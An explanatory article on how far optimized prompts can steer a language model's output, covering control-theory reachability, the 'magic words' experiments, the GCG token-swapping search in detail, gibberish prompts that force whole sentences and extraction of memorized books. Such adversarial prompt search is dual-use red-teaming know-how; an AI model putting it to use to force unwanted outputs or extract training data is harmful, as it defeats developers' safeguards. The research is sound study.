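# How much of a language model's output space optimized prompts can reach

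## What does it mean for a prompt to reach an output?

A large language model continues a piece of text, called the prompt, by estimating how likely each possible next word is, adding one, and repeating. People mostly write prompts by hand, as questions or instructions. But a computer can also search for a prompt that makes the model produce an output chosen in advance, such as a line from an encyclopedia or a string of random words. These optimized prompts often look like nothing a person would type. Since 2023, several groups have used ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system through its inputs, to ask which outputs a prompt can produce at all. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as producing an output.

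### From a prompt to the next token

Language models do not work on words directly. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. V denotes the number of tokens in that vocabulary. It is about 30,000 for the Llama models and 65,536 for the Falcon models that Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested in *What's the Magic Word?*

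For every token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, and it passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a fresh vector for each token position from the old vector there and, through a mechanism known as attention, from the vectors at earlier positions. These internal vectors are the model's activations. From the final activation at the last position the model computes V scores, one for each token that could come next, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

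P(v) = exp(s(v)/T) / [sum over all tokens u of exp(s(u)/T)]

Here s(v) is the score of token v, and T is the temperature, a positive number that whoever runs the model can set. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
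|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0.879 | 0.705 | 0.547 |
| b | 2 | 0.119 | 0.259 | 0.331 |
| c | 0 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.122 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here a. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at T = 1 it picks c about once in 28 draws. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token more strongly, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as T approaches zero. Either way, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a special stop token or the output reaches a length limit. The same prompt always leads to the same output under greedy decoding, but may lead to different outputs under sampling.

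### Surprisal and KL divergence

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer, so it is easier to work with surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability, measured in bits. If a text has three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its probability is 1/64, so sampling would produce it about once in 64 tries. Its surprisal is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits.

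KL divergence is the average extra surprisal from predicting with one probability distribution when another is the true one. Suppose that after the words "Would you like some" people write "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half, while a model gives "tea" a probability of 3/4 and "coffee" 1/4. Under the true probabilities, each word carries 1 bit of surprisal. Under the model's probabilities, "tea" carries 0.42 bits and "coffee" 2 bits, an average of 1.21. The KL divergence is the difference between the two averages, 0.21 bits. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and infinite if the model gives zero probability to something people write.

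Training uses the same quantity. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure as a search for the model weights that minimize the total surprisal of text from the internet. That pushes the model towards the human distribution, meaning the probabilities with which people write each continuation after each preceding text. A model trained only this way is an imitator. Besides how many outputs an input can reach, we can ask whether an imitator's outputs stay within the human range when a search chooses inputs that no person would write. The answer is not obvious, even though an imitator learns what people write.

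### Text prompts, soft prompts and altered activations

A text prompt, which papers often call a hard prompt, is a sequence of tokens from the vocabulary, so anyone who can type into a model can use one. The number of prompts of a given length is finite but large. With Falcon's vocabulary, there are 2^160 prompts of ten tokens, or about 10^48.

A soft prompt is a sequence of freely chosen vectors fed into the model's first layer, where token vectors would normally go. Soatto and colleagues point out that combinations of token vectors generally do not correspond to any token. For example, the point halfway between the vectors for "tea" and "coffee" can be part of a soft prompt, but no typed text produces it. Every text prompt is also a soft prompt, one whose vectors all belong to tokens, so k soft positions can reach at least every output that k tokens can.

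The third kind of input acts further inside the model, on its activations. *When control meets large language models*, a review by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), describes the usual method, which replaces the activation a at some layer with a + λv, where v is a chosen vector and λ sets its strength. One way to get v is to average the activations over sentences in one style and subtract the average over sentences in other styles. The weights don't change, and the effect ends with the run. Nosrati and colleagues note that there is still no formal theory of what this method can reach.

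### The reachable set

Most of this literature builds on a definition from Bhargava and colleagues. Given a fixed starting text x0, an output y is reachable if some prompt u of at most k tokens, placed before x0, makes the model immediately generate y under greedy decoding. The reachable set for a given x0 and k contains every such y.

Suppose the starting text is "The capital of France is" and the required output is "purple". Without a prompt, any decent model continues with "Paris". The word "purple" belongs to the reachable set for k = 10 if at least one string of ten tokens or fewer, placed before the starting text, makes "purple" the most likely next token. The string may be gibberish. Each starting text has its own reachable set. Putting the prompt before the starting text is a design choice, as Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge. It suits the completion of a partial sentence, but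 a user who types after a developer's fixed instructions adds text at the end instead.

They call a model output controllable if, for every starting text, the reachable set contains every possible token sequence. Nobody can check that by experiment, so they also define a statistical version. Given a set of pairs, each with a starting text and a required output, a model is k-ε controllable if the share of outputs that no prompt of k tokens can reach is at most ε. For example, if ten-token prompts can't reach the required output in three of 100 pairs, ε is 0.03.

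In the control-theory picture, the controller can, at each step, either write the next token or leave it to the model, and so could write the output y themselves. Bhargava and colleagues rightly disregard this "trivial solution", because it would put every output in the reachable set of every model, including one with random weights, and the set would then carry no information about the model. So the controller writes only u, the starting text stays fixed, and the model has to generate every token of y.

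*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) loosens the definition in a different way. The input can be a prompt or a change to the activations, the exchange can run over several turns, and the target can be a measurable property of the text, such as its length or formality, instead of an exact text.

### How strong a claim is "reachable"?

In the weakest sense, a prompt reaches an output if the output has a probability above zero. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, and a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every string is reachable from every prompt, even an empty one. In *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019) treated this as a defect because it spreads probability over many implausible outputs. This definition doesn't help predict what a model will produce. A text of 100 tokens, each with probability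 1/65,536, has a surprisal of 1,600 bits, so it would take 2^1600 samples on average to produce it. Some strings also become unreachable under common sampling methods that discard the least likely tokens before each draw. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) contrasts these methods with plain softmax.

A more useful requirement is a probability of at least p. Soatto and colleagues define a set this way, calling the threshold θ, and reserve the word "controllable" for the case where θ is close to 1. A threshold close to 1 is hard to meet for long texts, because 100 tokens that each have probability 0.99 make a text with probability 0.37.

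Under greedy decoding, a prompt reaches an output if each token is the most likely one given the prompt and the tokens before it, however small its lead. Any text with a probability above one half meets this condition, because each of its tokens must also have a probability above one half. But greedy decoding can also produce very unlikely texts. If a text has twenty tokens and each ranks first with probability 0.4, greedy decoding produces it every time, while sampling at T = 1 produces it about once in 90 million tries. A result about greedy decoding can therefore overstate how often an ordinary user, whose software samples, would see the output.

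A definition of reaching an output can also take the length of the prompt into account. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) looks for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given text exactly, and divides the length of the text by the length of that prompt. It counts a text from the training data as memorized when this ratio is above 1. In one example, a search added a couple of tokens, "Iron imper", to a request for a famous quote, and Llama-2-7B-chat replied with the saying that begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius".

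Finally, a prompt that produces an output may exist even if nobody can find it. Nobody can try all 2^160 ten-token prompts, so experiments rely on searches that test a tiny fraction of them. A successful search proves that an output is reachable, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is unreachable, which is why Bhargava and colleagues describe their measurements as a lower bound on the reachable set. Searches can also miss the shortest prompt that works. Schwarzschild and colleagues look for it by starting from five tokens, then trying a shorter prompt after each success and a longer one after each failure. The length they end with is an upper bound on the true minimum.

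Cheng and colleagues get a guarantee from sampling, but for a much coarser question. They draw random inputs from a chosen distribution and record which values of the measured property appear. If the property has N possible values and each value of interest has a probability of at least p, then taking the larger of N and log(δ/N)/log(1 − p) samples will show all of those values with probability at least 1 − δ. With ten values and p and δ both at 0.05, that is 104 samples. The approach fails for exact texts because N is then the number of possible texts. A value that never appears is rare among inputs of the sampled kind, but an optimized prompt might still produce it.

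All of these grades concern a single output. One could also ask whether, for any desired set of next-token probabilities, some prompt produces it. *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs*, the blog post that accompanies the paper by Bhargava and colleagues, poses the open question of whether a prompt can bring the KL divergence from an arbitrary target to zero.

### The copying prompt

If there is no limit on length, a prompt can reach almost any output, because a competent model will write back whatever follows "Repeat the following text". Schwarzschild and colleagues use this to object to an earlier definition of memorization, which counts a training text as memorized if any prompt elicits it. Under that definition, a model that is good at repeating would have memorized everything.

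Language models do not always copy text reliably. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly, but on long runs of one repeated letter they often stopped early or ran on too long, and Qwen3.5 sometimes returned nothing. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found accuracy often well below 50% on longer strings built to contain many repeated pieces. They attribute this to models copying partly by matching the last few tokens to an earlier place in the prompt and continuing from there, which goes wrong when many places look alike. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, also found errors when models reproduced passages from contracts, scientific papers and code.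 The models swapped in a plausible wrong token or continued past the end of the passage.

These failures do not show that the strings are unreachable, because each test used a fixed form of request, and an output is reachable if any prompt produces it. For ordinary text of moderate length, the copying prompt works well enough that the existence of such a prompt is unsurprising.

A prompt that asks the model to copy a text must contain the whole text, so it is always longer than its output. If the prompt must be much shorter than the output, the model has to supply most of the output, either by recalling stored text or by computing it. Schwarzschild and colleagues give "count from 1 to 1000" as an example of the second. A fixed starting text also makes copying harder, because it separates the words to copy from the output and makes a different ending more likely. The informative experiments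 therefore use short prompts, a starting text the experimenter cannot change, or both.

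## How often can a short text prompt force a chosen next word?

Bhargava and colleagues combine short prompts with a fixed starting text and limit the output to a single token. In the 2023 version of their paper, they asked whether there is always a prompt that makes a model correctly predict the next word of a text, and they called such a prompt a "magic word". The 2024 revision also covers wrong or absurd next words, for which the success rate is much lower.

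The tests used Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, three base models from 2023. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. Base models are trained to imitate text and have no further training as assistants.

### k-ε controllability on ten examples

When every target is a single token y, the ε in k-ε controllability is a simple fraction for each prompt limit k:

ε(k) = [number of pairs for which no prompt of at most k tokens makes y the most likely next token] / [number of pairs]

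If ε is 0, every pair has a prompt that works, and if ε is 1, no pair does. Raising k cannot increase ε, because every prompt that fits the smaller limit also fits the larger one.

This invented dataset has ten pairs. The third column gives the length of the shortest prompt that works, which nobody knows in practice. The last column gives the length of the shortest prompt a search finds.

| Starting text | Target | Shortest that works | Shortest found |
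|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | Paris | 0 | 1 |
| She poured the tea into a | cup | 0 | 1 |
| The river flows into the | sea | 1 | 1 |
| He was born in | March | 1 | 1 |
| The band released its first | single | 1 | 1 |
| The museum opened in | Vienna | 2 | 2 |
| The train arrived at | noon | 2 | 3 |
| The capital of France is | purple | 4 | 6 |
| The river flows into the | violin | 7 | none |
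| She poured the tea into a | although | none up to 10 | none |

With k = 2, working prompts exist for seven of the ten pairs, so ε is 0.3. It falls to 0.2 at k = 4, where "purple" also has a working prompt, and to 0.1 at k = 10, where only "although" still has none. An experimenter sees only the last column, and would report an ε of 0.4 at k = 2 and 0.2 at k = 10. A measured ε can be too high but never too low, because every success comes from a prompt that works.

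The value also depends on the choice of pairs. If the dataset contained only the first seven rows, the same model would have an ε of 0 at k = 2. So a figure such as "97% controllable" means little without a description of the targets. Bhargava and colleagues got very different figures from three sets of targets.

### How the search works

Tokens are discrete, so a prompt can't be adjusted gradually toward a chosen next word. An alternative is to try every possible prompt, which is feasible for prompts of one token. Running a 7-billion-weight model on all 65,536 tokens of Falcon's vocabulary takes one to four minutes on a high-end graphics processor. There are 4.3 billion two-token prompts, and running them all at the same speed would take between six weeks and six months.

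For prompts of up to three tokens, Bhargava and colleagues therefore use their own shortcut, greedy back-generation. If the starting text is "The capital of France is" and the target is "purple", the program first tries each token of the vocabulary in front of the starting text and keeps the one that makes "purple" most probable. Then it tries every token in front of that one, keeps the best again, and so on. Each added token requires only one pass through the vocabulary.

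The program can miss effective prompts because it never revises an earlier choice. Two tokens may work only in combination, and if the one next to the starting text has little effect by itself, the program will have discarded it in the first round.

For prompts of four tokens or more, they found that an existing method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), did better. It starts from a random prompt of the full length and improves it by swapping one token at a time. The difficulty is to know which swaps are worth trying, and calculus helps here. Although tokens are discrete, the model does smooth arithmetic on their vectors. One backward pass through the model gives, for each prompt position, a gradient g: a list of numbers for how fast the target's log-probability would rise if each component of the vector at that position increased slightly. Replacing the current token, with vector e, by another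 token, with vector e', should then change the log-probability by about

g · (e' − e)

where the dot means multiplying matching components and adding up. Suppose the vectors have two components, g is (2, −1) and the current token's vector is (0.2, 0.5). A token at (1.0, 0.1) has a predicted gain of 2 × 0.8 + (−1) × (−0.4) = 2.0. A token at (0.3, 0.9) has a predicted loss of 0.2, so the program would prefer the former.

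The gradient's prediction is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist the most promising replacements for each position, 128 in these experiments. It then makes 768 copies of the prompt, replaces the token at one random position in each with a random token from that position's shortlist, and runs the model on all of them. The copy that gives the target the highest probability becomes the new prompt. The search stops after 34 rounds. In the published pseudocode, the best copy replaces the old prompt even if the old one was better, so a round can lower the target's probability.

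For each pair, the back-off procedure tries greedy back-generation at one, two and three tokens, then GCG at four, six, eight and ten. It stops when a prompt makes the target the most likely next token, and records that prompt's length. If all seven attempts fail, it records a failure. The recorded length can therefore exceed the true minimum, and it is never five, seven or nine.

A failed pair on Falcon-7b takes about 300,000 trial prompts and, at the reported speeds, 11 to 20 minutes. On Falcon-40b, a failed pair takes 30 to 90 minutes on several processors, which explains why the larger model was tested on fewer pairs.

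The search goal also differs slightly from the success criterion, because both methods try to raise the target's probability, but a prompt succeeds only if the target ranks first. A prompt that gives "purple" a probability of 0.45 fails if "Paris" has 0.5, while one that gives it 0.1 succeeds if every other token has less. Even for one-token prompts, where greedy back-generation tries the whole vocabulary, it keeps the token that makes the target most probable, and a different token might have ranked the target first.

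### Results for three sets of targets

All the experiments start with passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In the main test, these passages are 8 to 32 tokens long.

| Targets | Model | Pairs | Reached with at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token | Falcon-7b | 5,000 | 97.16% |
| | Llama-7b | 5,000 | 98.64% |
| | Falcon-40b | 500 | 97.00% |
| The 75 likeliest tokens | Falcon-7b | 1,875 | 89.39% |
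| | Llama-7b | 1,875 | 85.49% |
| | Falcon-40b | 750 | 85.71% |
| Tokens from the whole ranking | Falcon-7b | 616 | 46.43% |

In the test with true next tokens, the target is the word or word piece that follows in the article. The search failed for 142 of the 5,000 pairs on Falcon-7b, 68 on Llama-7b and 15 of the 500 on Falcon-40b, so it succeeded at least 97% of the time on each model. The 2023 abstract announced this result, and it is the one people usually quote. But the targets are easy, because the models were trained to predict such tokens and often already rank the true one first or close to first. Some of these pairs need no prompt at all. The result mostly shows that a short prompt can correct a model's remaining mistakes on ordinary text.

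In another test, Bhargava and colleagues took 25 starting texts (10 for Falcon-40b) and targeted the 75 next tokens that the model ranked most likely after each one. Many of these would be odd continuations, though the model gives each some probability before any prompt is added. Averaged over the three models, the search reached 86.9% of the targets. All 1,875 pairs come from 25 passages, so a few difficult passages could shift the result by several points.

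A much harder test draws each target at random from Falcon-7b's full vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so nearly all targets are absurd in context. On average, fewer than one of the 616 targets drawn would be among the model's 75 most likely next tokens, so this test barely overlaps with the previous one. The search reached 286 of the 616 targets, or 46.43%, with a statistical margin of about four points either way. Computing time limited the test to Falcon-7b, so we can't tell whether Llama-7b or the larger Falcon would have done better.

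Bhargava and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these scores, because each model family splits text into different tokens. Falcon's vocabulary is larger than Llama's, so it has over a thousand times as many possible ten-token prompts, and the target tokens are also different units of text. The scores don't give a consistent order anyway, since Llama-7b scores highest on true next tokens and lowest on the 75 most likely tokens.

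The search also reached more targets with longer prompts. The share of targets it failed to reach, ε, falls along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale as the prompt grows, so each additional token removes about the same fraction of the remaining failures. For example, if two more tokens cut ε from 40% to 20%, another two would cut it to about 10%. This pattern is based on seven prompt lengths, the longest being ten tokens, and may not continue for longer prompts. Even if it does, ε would keep shrinking without reaching zero.

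Longer starting texts had the opposite effect. In the 2023 version, ε rises with the number of fixed tokens, which agrees with the paper's theorem about a single attention layer. Intuitively, the more text follows the prompt, the less influence the prompt has on the next word.

### Why unlikely tokens didn't need longer prompts

Among the random targets that the search managed to force on Falcon-7b, the length of the prompt barely depended on the token's original rank. A token near the bottom of the ranking, with more than 60,000 others above it, needed no more prompt tokens than one near the middle. Bhargava and colleagues call it "intriguing" that a few tokens can often lift even the least likely token to first place.

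They also compared the length of the prompt with the target's initial surprisal, and surprisal predicted length poorly in all three tests. The exception is one corner of the plots, which they call an "exclusion zone". Targets that the model already considered quite likely (those with low surprisal) never needed a long prompt, but high surprisal was little help in predicting the length.

The comparison of initial rank and prompt length covers only the tokens that were reached. It leaves out more than half of the random targets, because the search found no prompt within ten tokens for them. Many of these may need 15 or 50 tokens. If the missing tokens were mostly the lowest-ranked ones, the plot could hide a strong link between rank and length. Likelihood does matter for success, since the rate falls from 97% for true next tokens to 87% for the 75 most likely tokens and 46% for random ones.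 The data support only the narrower claim that, among tokens reachable with a short prompt, initial rank is a poor predictor of how short the prompt can be.

Prompt length may depend little on the target's rank because many successful prompts contain the target, placed in front of the starting text along with a few tokens that encourage repetition. The search can use any token in the vocabulary, including the target, and language models tend to repeat what is already in their input. Mentioning a word takes one token whether the word is common or rare. Bhargava and colleagues plot which tokens occur most often in their prompts, but they do not test this explanation, so it remains a guess.

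### Why a failed search proves nothing

To check a prompt that the search found, anyone with the same model can put it in front of the starting text and run the model once. This proves only that the exact sequence of tokens works. If a person types the same characters, the tokenizer may produce different tokens, such as "purple" instead of "pur" and "ple", and the prompt may no longer work. The published algorithms don't check for this.

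The 330 missed targets do not show that Falcon-7b has 330 tokens it can't produce after those texts. Some may be out of reach for every ten-token prompt, but others may have thousands of working prompts that the search never came near. At this length, GCG starts from one random prompt and, in 34 rounds, tries about 26,000 of roughly 10^48 possible prompts. A second run from a different random prompt might succeed where this one failed. Because further searching can't undo a success, more rounds, more starting points or a better method can only raise the percentages in the table.

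Theory suggests that better programming won't make finding a prompt as easy as checking one. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that, for a model using greedy decoding, it is NP-complete to decide whether one prompt within a given length limit makes the model produce the required output for every starting text in a list. Proposed solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a method for solving them that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists.

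The result does not apply directly to the Falcon and Llama experiments. It concerns the worst case for a single prompt that must work for the whole list, with a length limit that can grow with the list. Bhargava and colleagues search for a separate prompt for each pair and limit it to ten tokens. Still, if there is no fast and reliable way to determine in general whether a prompt exists, failing to find one in twenty minutes is weak evidence that there is none.

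The search may miss many targets that a prompt could force. On Falcon-7b it failed for 199 of the 1,875 targets among the 75 likeliest tokens. These tokens are already in the top 0.12% of the model's vocabulary, and it would be surprising if no ten-token prompt could make them the most likely next token. One could measure the miss rate by giving the model a random ten-token prompt and a starting text, noting which token it produces, and then running the search with that token as the target. Since a working prompt is known to exist, every failure would be a failure of the search. But random prompts will mostly leave the model's usual continuation in place, so these targets would be easy, and the measured rate might be too low for absurd targets.

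With at most ten tokens, a prompt can force at least about 46% of random next tokens on Falcon-7b and nearly all the true next tokens on all three models. The experiments don't settle whether a prompt can force every token. The search failed on more than half of the random targets, but it may have missed prompts that work, so the true value of ε for random targets could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.54, give or take the sampling error.

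The lower bound applies to single tokens under greedy decoding. To force a longer passage, the same prompt must also force each token after the first, so the percentages don't directly measure how often that is possible.

### Does it hold for newer models?

No one seems to have repeated the three tests on models from 2025 or 2026, though recent studies have addressed related questions. In their 2026 review, Nosrati and colleagues still describe k-ε controllability as hard to analyse experimentally because the space of possible texts is so large and has so little structure.

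Cheng and colleagues found that three newer families of open models, SmolLM3, Qwen3 and Gemma3, were seldom fully controllable even on simple tasks, and that the results varied a lot with the model and the task. These results don't conflict with the 97%, because the two experiments test different things. Cheng and colleagues target properties of a text instead of exact tokens, and they sample ordinary prompts without searching for the best one. They also require that the same set of values be reachable from every starting text they sample, while Bhargava and colleagues count each pair separately.

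In *Lost in Sampling*, Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026) use "reachable" in another sense, for a word that survives common sampling filters, such as keeping only the k most likely tokens. They chose 100 fairly uncommon English words and found ten passages for each in books published before 1919. They then gave models, including the recent Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, the 256 tokens before the word. Averaged over many filter settings, the word survived in 29% of cases for base models and 27.7% for their chat-tuned versions. They did not search for prompts, so these figures show only how often an unusual but fitting word survives the filters before any attempt to force it.

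Searches over tokens do work on more recent models. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports prompts optimized for 17 open models, both base and instruction-tuned. Those searches had a different aim, which was to find a sequence of tokens that could replace a given natural-language prompt. In each optimized prompt, one token had far more influence than the rest. Nouns were the largest group of tokens overall, but in base models the most influential token was most often a punctuation mark. Falcon-7b and Llama-7b are also base models, so their short prompts may also owe much of their effect to a single token, though nobody has checked.

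It is hard to predict whether the percentages would be higher or lower on a current assistant. Training to follow instructions should make some targets much easier to force, because a plain request to answer with the word "purple" takes fewer than ten tokens. But the prompt in these experiments has to outweigh only 8 to 32 tokens of fixed text, and ε already rose with the length of the fixed text within that narrow range. An assistant usually runs with much longer instructions from its developer.

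## How long a passage can a short text prompt force?

To force a passage under greedy decoding, a prompt must make each token of the passage in turn the model's most likely next token. This is difficult partly because there are only so many short prompts and each leads to a single output, so they can force only a limited number of passages. This limit holds for any model and any search method.

### Counting prompts and outputs

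Take a fixed model and a fixed starting text. There are V^k prompts of k tokens, and greedy decoding turns each of them into one text, so together they yield at most V^k different texts. There are V^L possible texts of L tokens. The share of these that some k-token prompt can produce is therefore at most

V^k / V^L = V^(k − L)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens and about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens, so ten-token prompts can reach at most about one text in 10^423. Prompts of 20 tokens can reach at most about one in 10^376. Including prompts shorter than ten tokens hardly changes the first figure, because there is only about one of them for every 50,000 ten-token prompts.

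Sampling needs a different argument, since softmax gives every text some chance after every prompt. Suppose a text counts as reachable only if it has probability p or more after some prompt. The probabilities of all the L-token texts that can follow a given prompt add up to 1, so at most 1/p of them can have probability p or more, which is 100 texts when p is 1%. All V^k prompts together therefore reach at most V^k/p texts. In the earlier example, a threshold of 1% allows at most one 100-token text in 10^421, and a threshold of one in a billion allows one in 10^414. For the bound to allow every text, p would have to fall to about 10^-423, and a text that unlikely would never be sampled in practice.

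*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* proves a general version of this result. If prompts can be at most a fixed fraction of the output's length, then beyond a certain output length there is always some text that no such prompt can give a required probability. That length doesn't depend on the model's weights. It is ten tokens when prompts can be at most half as long as the output and the required probability is 1%.

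### Counting only plausible English

Nearly all of the 10^470 texts are strings of unrelated tokens, which few people would want a model to write. The share of ordinary English passages that a short prompt can reach is a more useful measure.

If English averages 3 bits of surprisal per token, a typical 100-token passage has a surprisal of about 300 bits, so its probability is about 2^-300. Because probabilities add up to 1, there are about 2^300 such passages. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each prompt token carries 15.6 bits, so there are about 2^156 ten-token prompts. Even if each prompt forced a different passage, these prompts could reach at most about one typical passage in 2^144, or 2 × 10^43.

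The exact figure depends heavily on the assumed surprisal:

| Assumed bits per token | Plausible 100-token passages | Largest share that ten-token prompts can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^100 | All of them |
| 2 | 2^200 | 1 in 2 × 10^13 |
| 3 | 2^300 | 1 in 2 × 10^43 |
| 4 | 2^400 | 1 in 3 × 10^73 |

The limit excludes most passages unless English carries less than about 1.6 bits per token. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) has figures for a rough check. They gave Llama 3.1 70B stretches of 50 tokens from books outside its training data and measured the probability of the next 50 tokens. Even the most predictable continuation in each book had a probability between 10^-27 and 10^-21, which is 70 to 90 bits, or 1.4 to 1.8 bits per token. An ordinary continuation must carry more, so 3 bits per token is a reasonable guess for the average.

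If English carries about 3 bits per token, one prompt token can hold as much information as about five tokens of English. Ten-token prompts could therefore cover every plausible passage of up to about 52 tokens, if no two prompts led to the same passage and none led to nonsense. Covering random strings would take at least one prompt token per output token. Real models are unlikely to come near either limit.

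### Which passages remain within reach

The number of short prompts limits how many strings they can reach, but it doesn't exclude any particular string. Someone could train a model to answer the single token "purple" with any 100-token text. Which strings are reachable depends on what the model learned in training.

Strings with low surprisal are much easier to force. Suppose the model's first choice, given the earlier tokens, is already correct at 90 of the 100 positions in an encyclopedia passage. The prompt then has to change only ten choices without disturbing the other 90. In a random string of the same length, the first choice is almost never correct, so the prompt has to change about 100 choices, each to an unrelated token. A ten-token prompt carries too little information to specify them all.

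Memorized text is an extreme case of low surprisal. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) loosely defines memorization as a model placing unusually high probability on specific sequences from its training data. A prompt only has to get the model to start such a sequence, because each token it writes helps it predict the next.

A short prompt can force a very long passage. In an experiment described in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, a 304-page book, from the six tokens "Mr. and Mrs. D". The generated text scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. The experiment used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step and returns the most probable one it has found. In addition to the six tokens,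 the program gave the model the next chapter heading whenever it tried to stop at the end of a chapter.

This is compatible with the counting limit. Even with a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^28 six-token prompts, far more than there are books. But most of the 200 books in the study yielded little or no text when the model was given 50 tokens to continue. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) reproduced *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* very closely from its first 500 tokens, using a model from the Llama 3 70B family. They had less success with other books and found extraction rates rose with a book's popularity, probably because popular books appear many times in the training data.

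Natural text also has an advantage over random strings when the model hasn't memorized it, though the evidence comes from soft prompts. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) found that the same number of prompt vectors could reach longer passages when the text came from old books than when it was random.

### Forcing whole sentences with gibberish

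Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, tested how often text prompts can force a complete sentence from the 7B and 13B versions of two chat models, LLaMA2-Chat and Vicuna. The targets included 200 opening sentences from Wikipedia articles, 200 news titles and 200 opening sentences from corporate emails. For each target, they ran GCG, the token-swapping search, for 1,000 rounds on a 20-token prompt. A prompt succeeded if the model's greedy output contained the exact target. The only fixed starting text was the usual conversation format, so there was no other content to counteract the prompt, unlike in the Falcon and Llama tests on single words.

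| Model | Wikipedia sentences | News titles | Email sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

The successful prompts look like nonsense. For example, LLaMA2-7B wrote a sentence about Hennepin Avenue, a street in Minneapolis, when given a prompt that mixed code fragments and foreign words with "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota".

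Success fell steeply with the length of the target. For targets of up to ten tokens, the success rate was 91% on Vicuna-7B and 71% on LLaMA2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it was below 20% on Vicuna-7B and below 10% on LLaMA2-7B. If every token carried the same risk of failure, a success rate of 91% at ten tokens would fall only to about 79% at 25 tokens. Later tokens therefore seem harder to force than the first ones, although the longer targets may also have been harder for other reasons, and every search had 1,000 rounds regardless of the target's length.

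Cherepanova and Zou suggest that a gibberish prompt mainly affects the first tokens the model generates, after which the model relies increasingly on the words it has already written. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* contains a similar theorem. If the prompt grows more slowly than the output, its effect on the average surprisal per token approaches zero as the output gets longer. The theorem doesn't specify how long the output must be for the effect to become small, so it can't predict what should happen at 22 tokens. It is also consistent with the Harry Potter result. Given the earlier pages of the book, Llama 3.1 70B predicts the next words well with or without the opening seed, so the average surprisal is low in both cases.

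Longer prompts succeed more often. When Cherepanova and Zou lengthened the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens on LLaMA2-7B, the success rate rose from 40% to 67% on Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% on news titles.

They also expected success to depend on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token in bits, so a text that averages 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8. They found no clear trend across individual targets. The sets with lower average perplexity did have higher success rates, but this is weak evidence because there were only four sets (the fourth contained the remaining targets, which were harmful strings). The result was much clearer for random strings of tokens, where fewer than 3% of the searches succeeded.

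The counting limit can't explain most of these failures. Llama's vocabulary gives about 15 bits per token, so a 20-token prompt carries about 300 bits, while a 25-token sentence at 3 bits per token needs only 75. Even random strings of up to 20 tokens are within the limit, though that doesn't guarantee that a prompt exists for any of them. As in the single-word tests, GCG may have failed to find some prompts that would have worked.

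### Are gibberish prompts better than plain requests?

Cherepanova and Zou compared their prompts with "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target. For each, they computed the average loss per token, which is surprisal on a different logarithmic scale. The table gives their results for Wikipedia sentences. The probabilities are converted from the losses, assuming natural logarithms, and show what probability each token would have if every token in the target were equally likely.

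| Model | Loss, gibberish prompt | Loss, plain request | Probability per token, gibberish | Probability per token, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.60 | 1.90 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.53 | 1.57 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The gibberish made the target far more likely than the plain request did on the LLaMA models, but the plain request worked better on the Vicuna models. Cherepanova and Zou attribute the Vicuna result to those models' extensive tuning on conversations shared by users.

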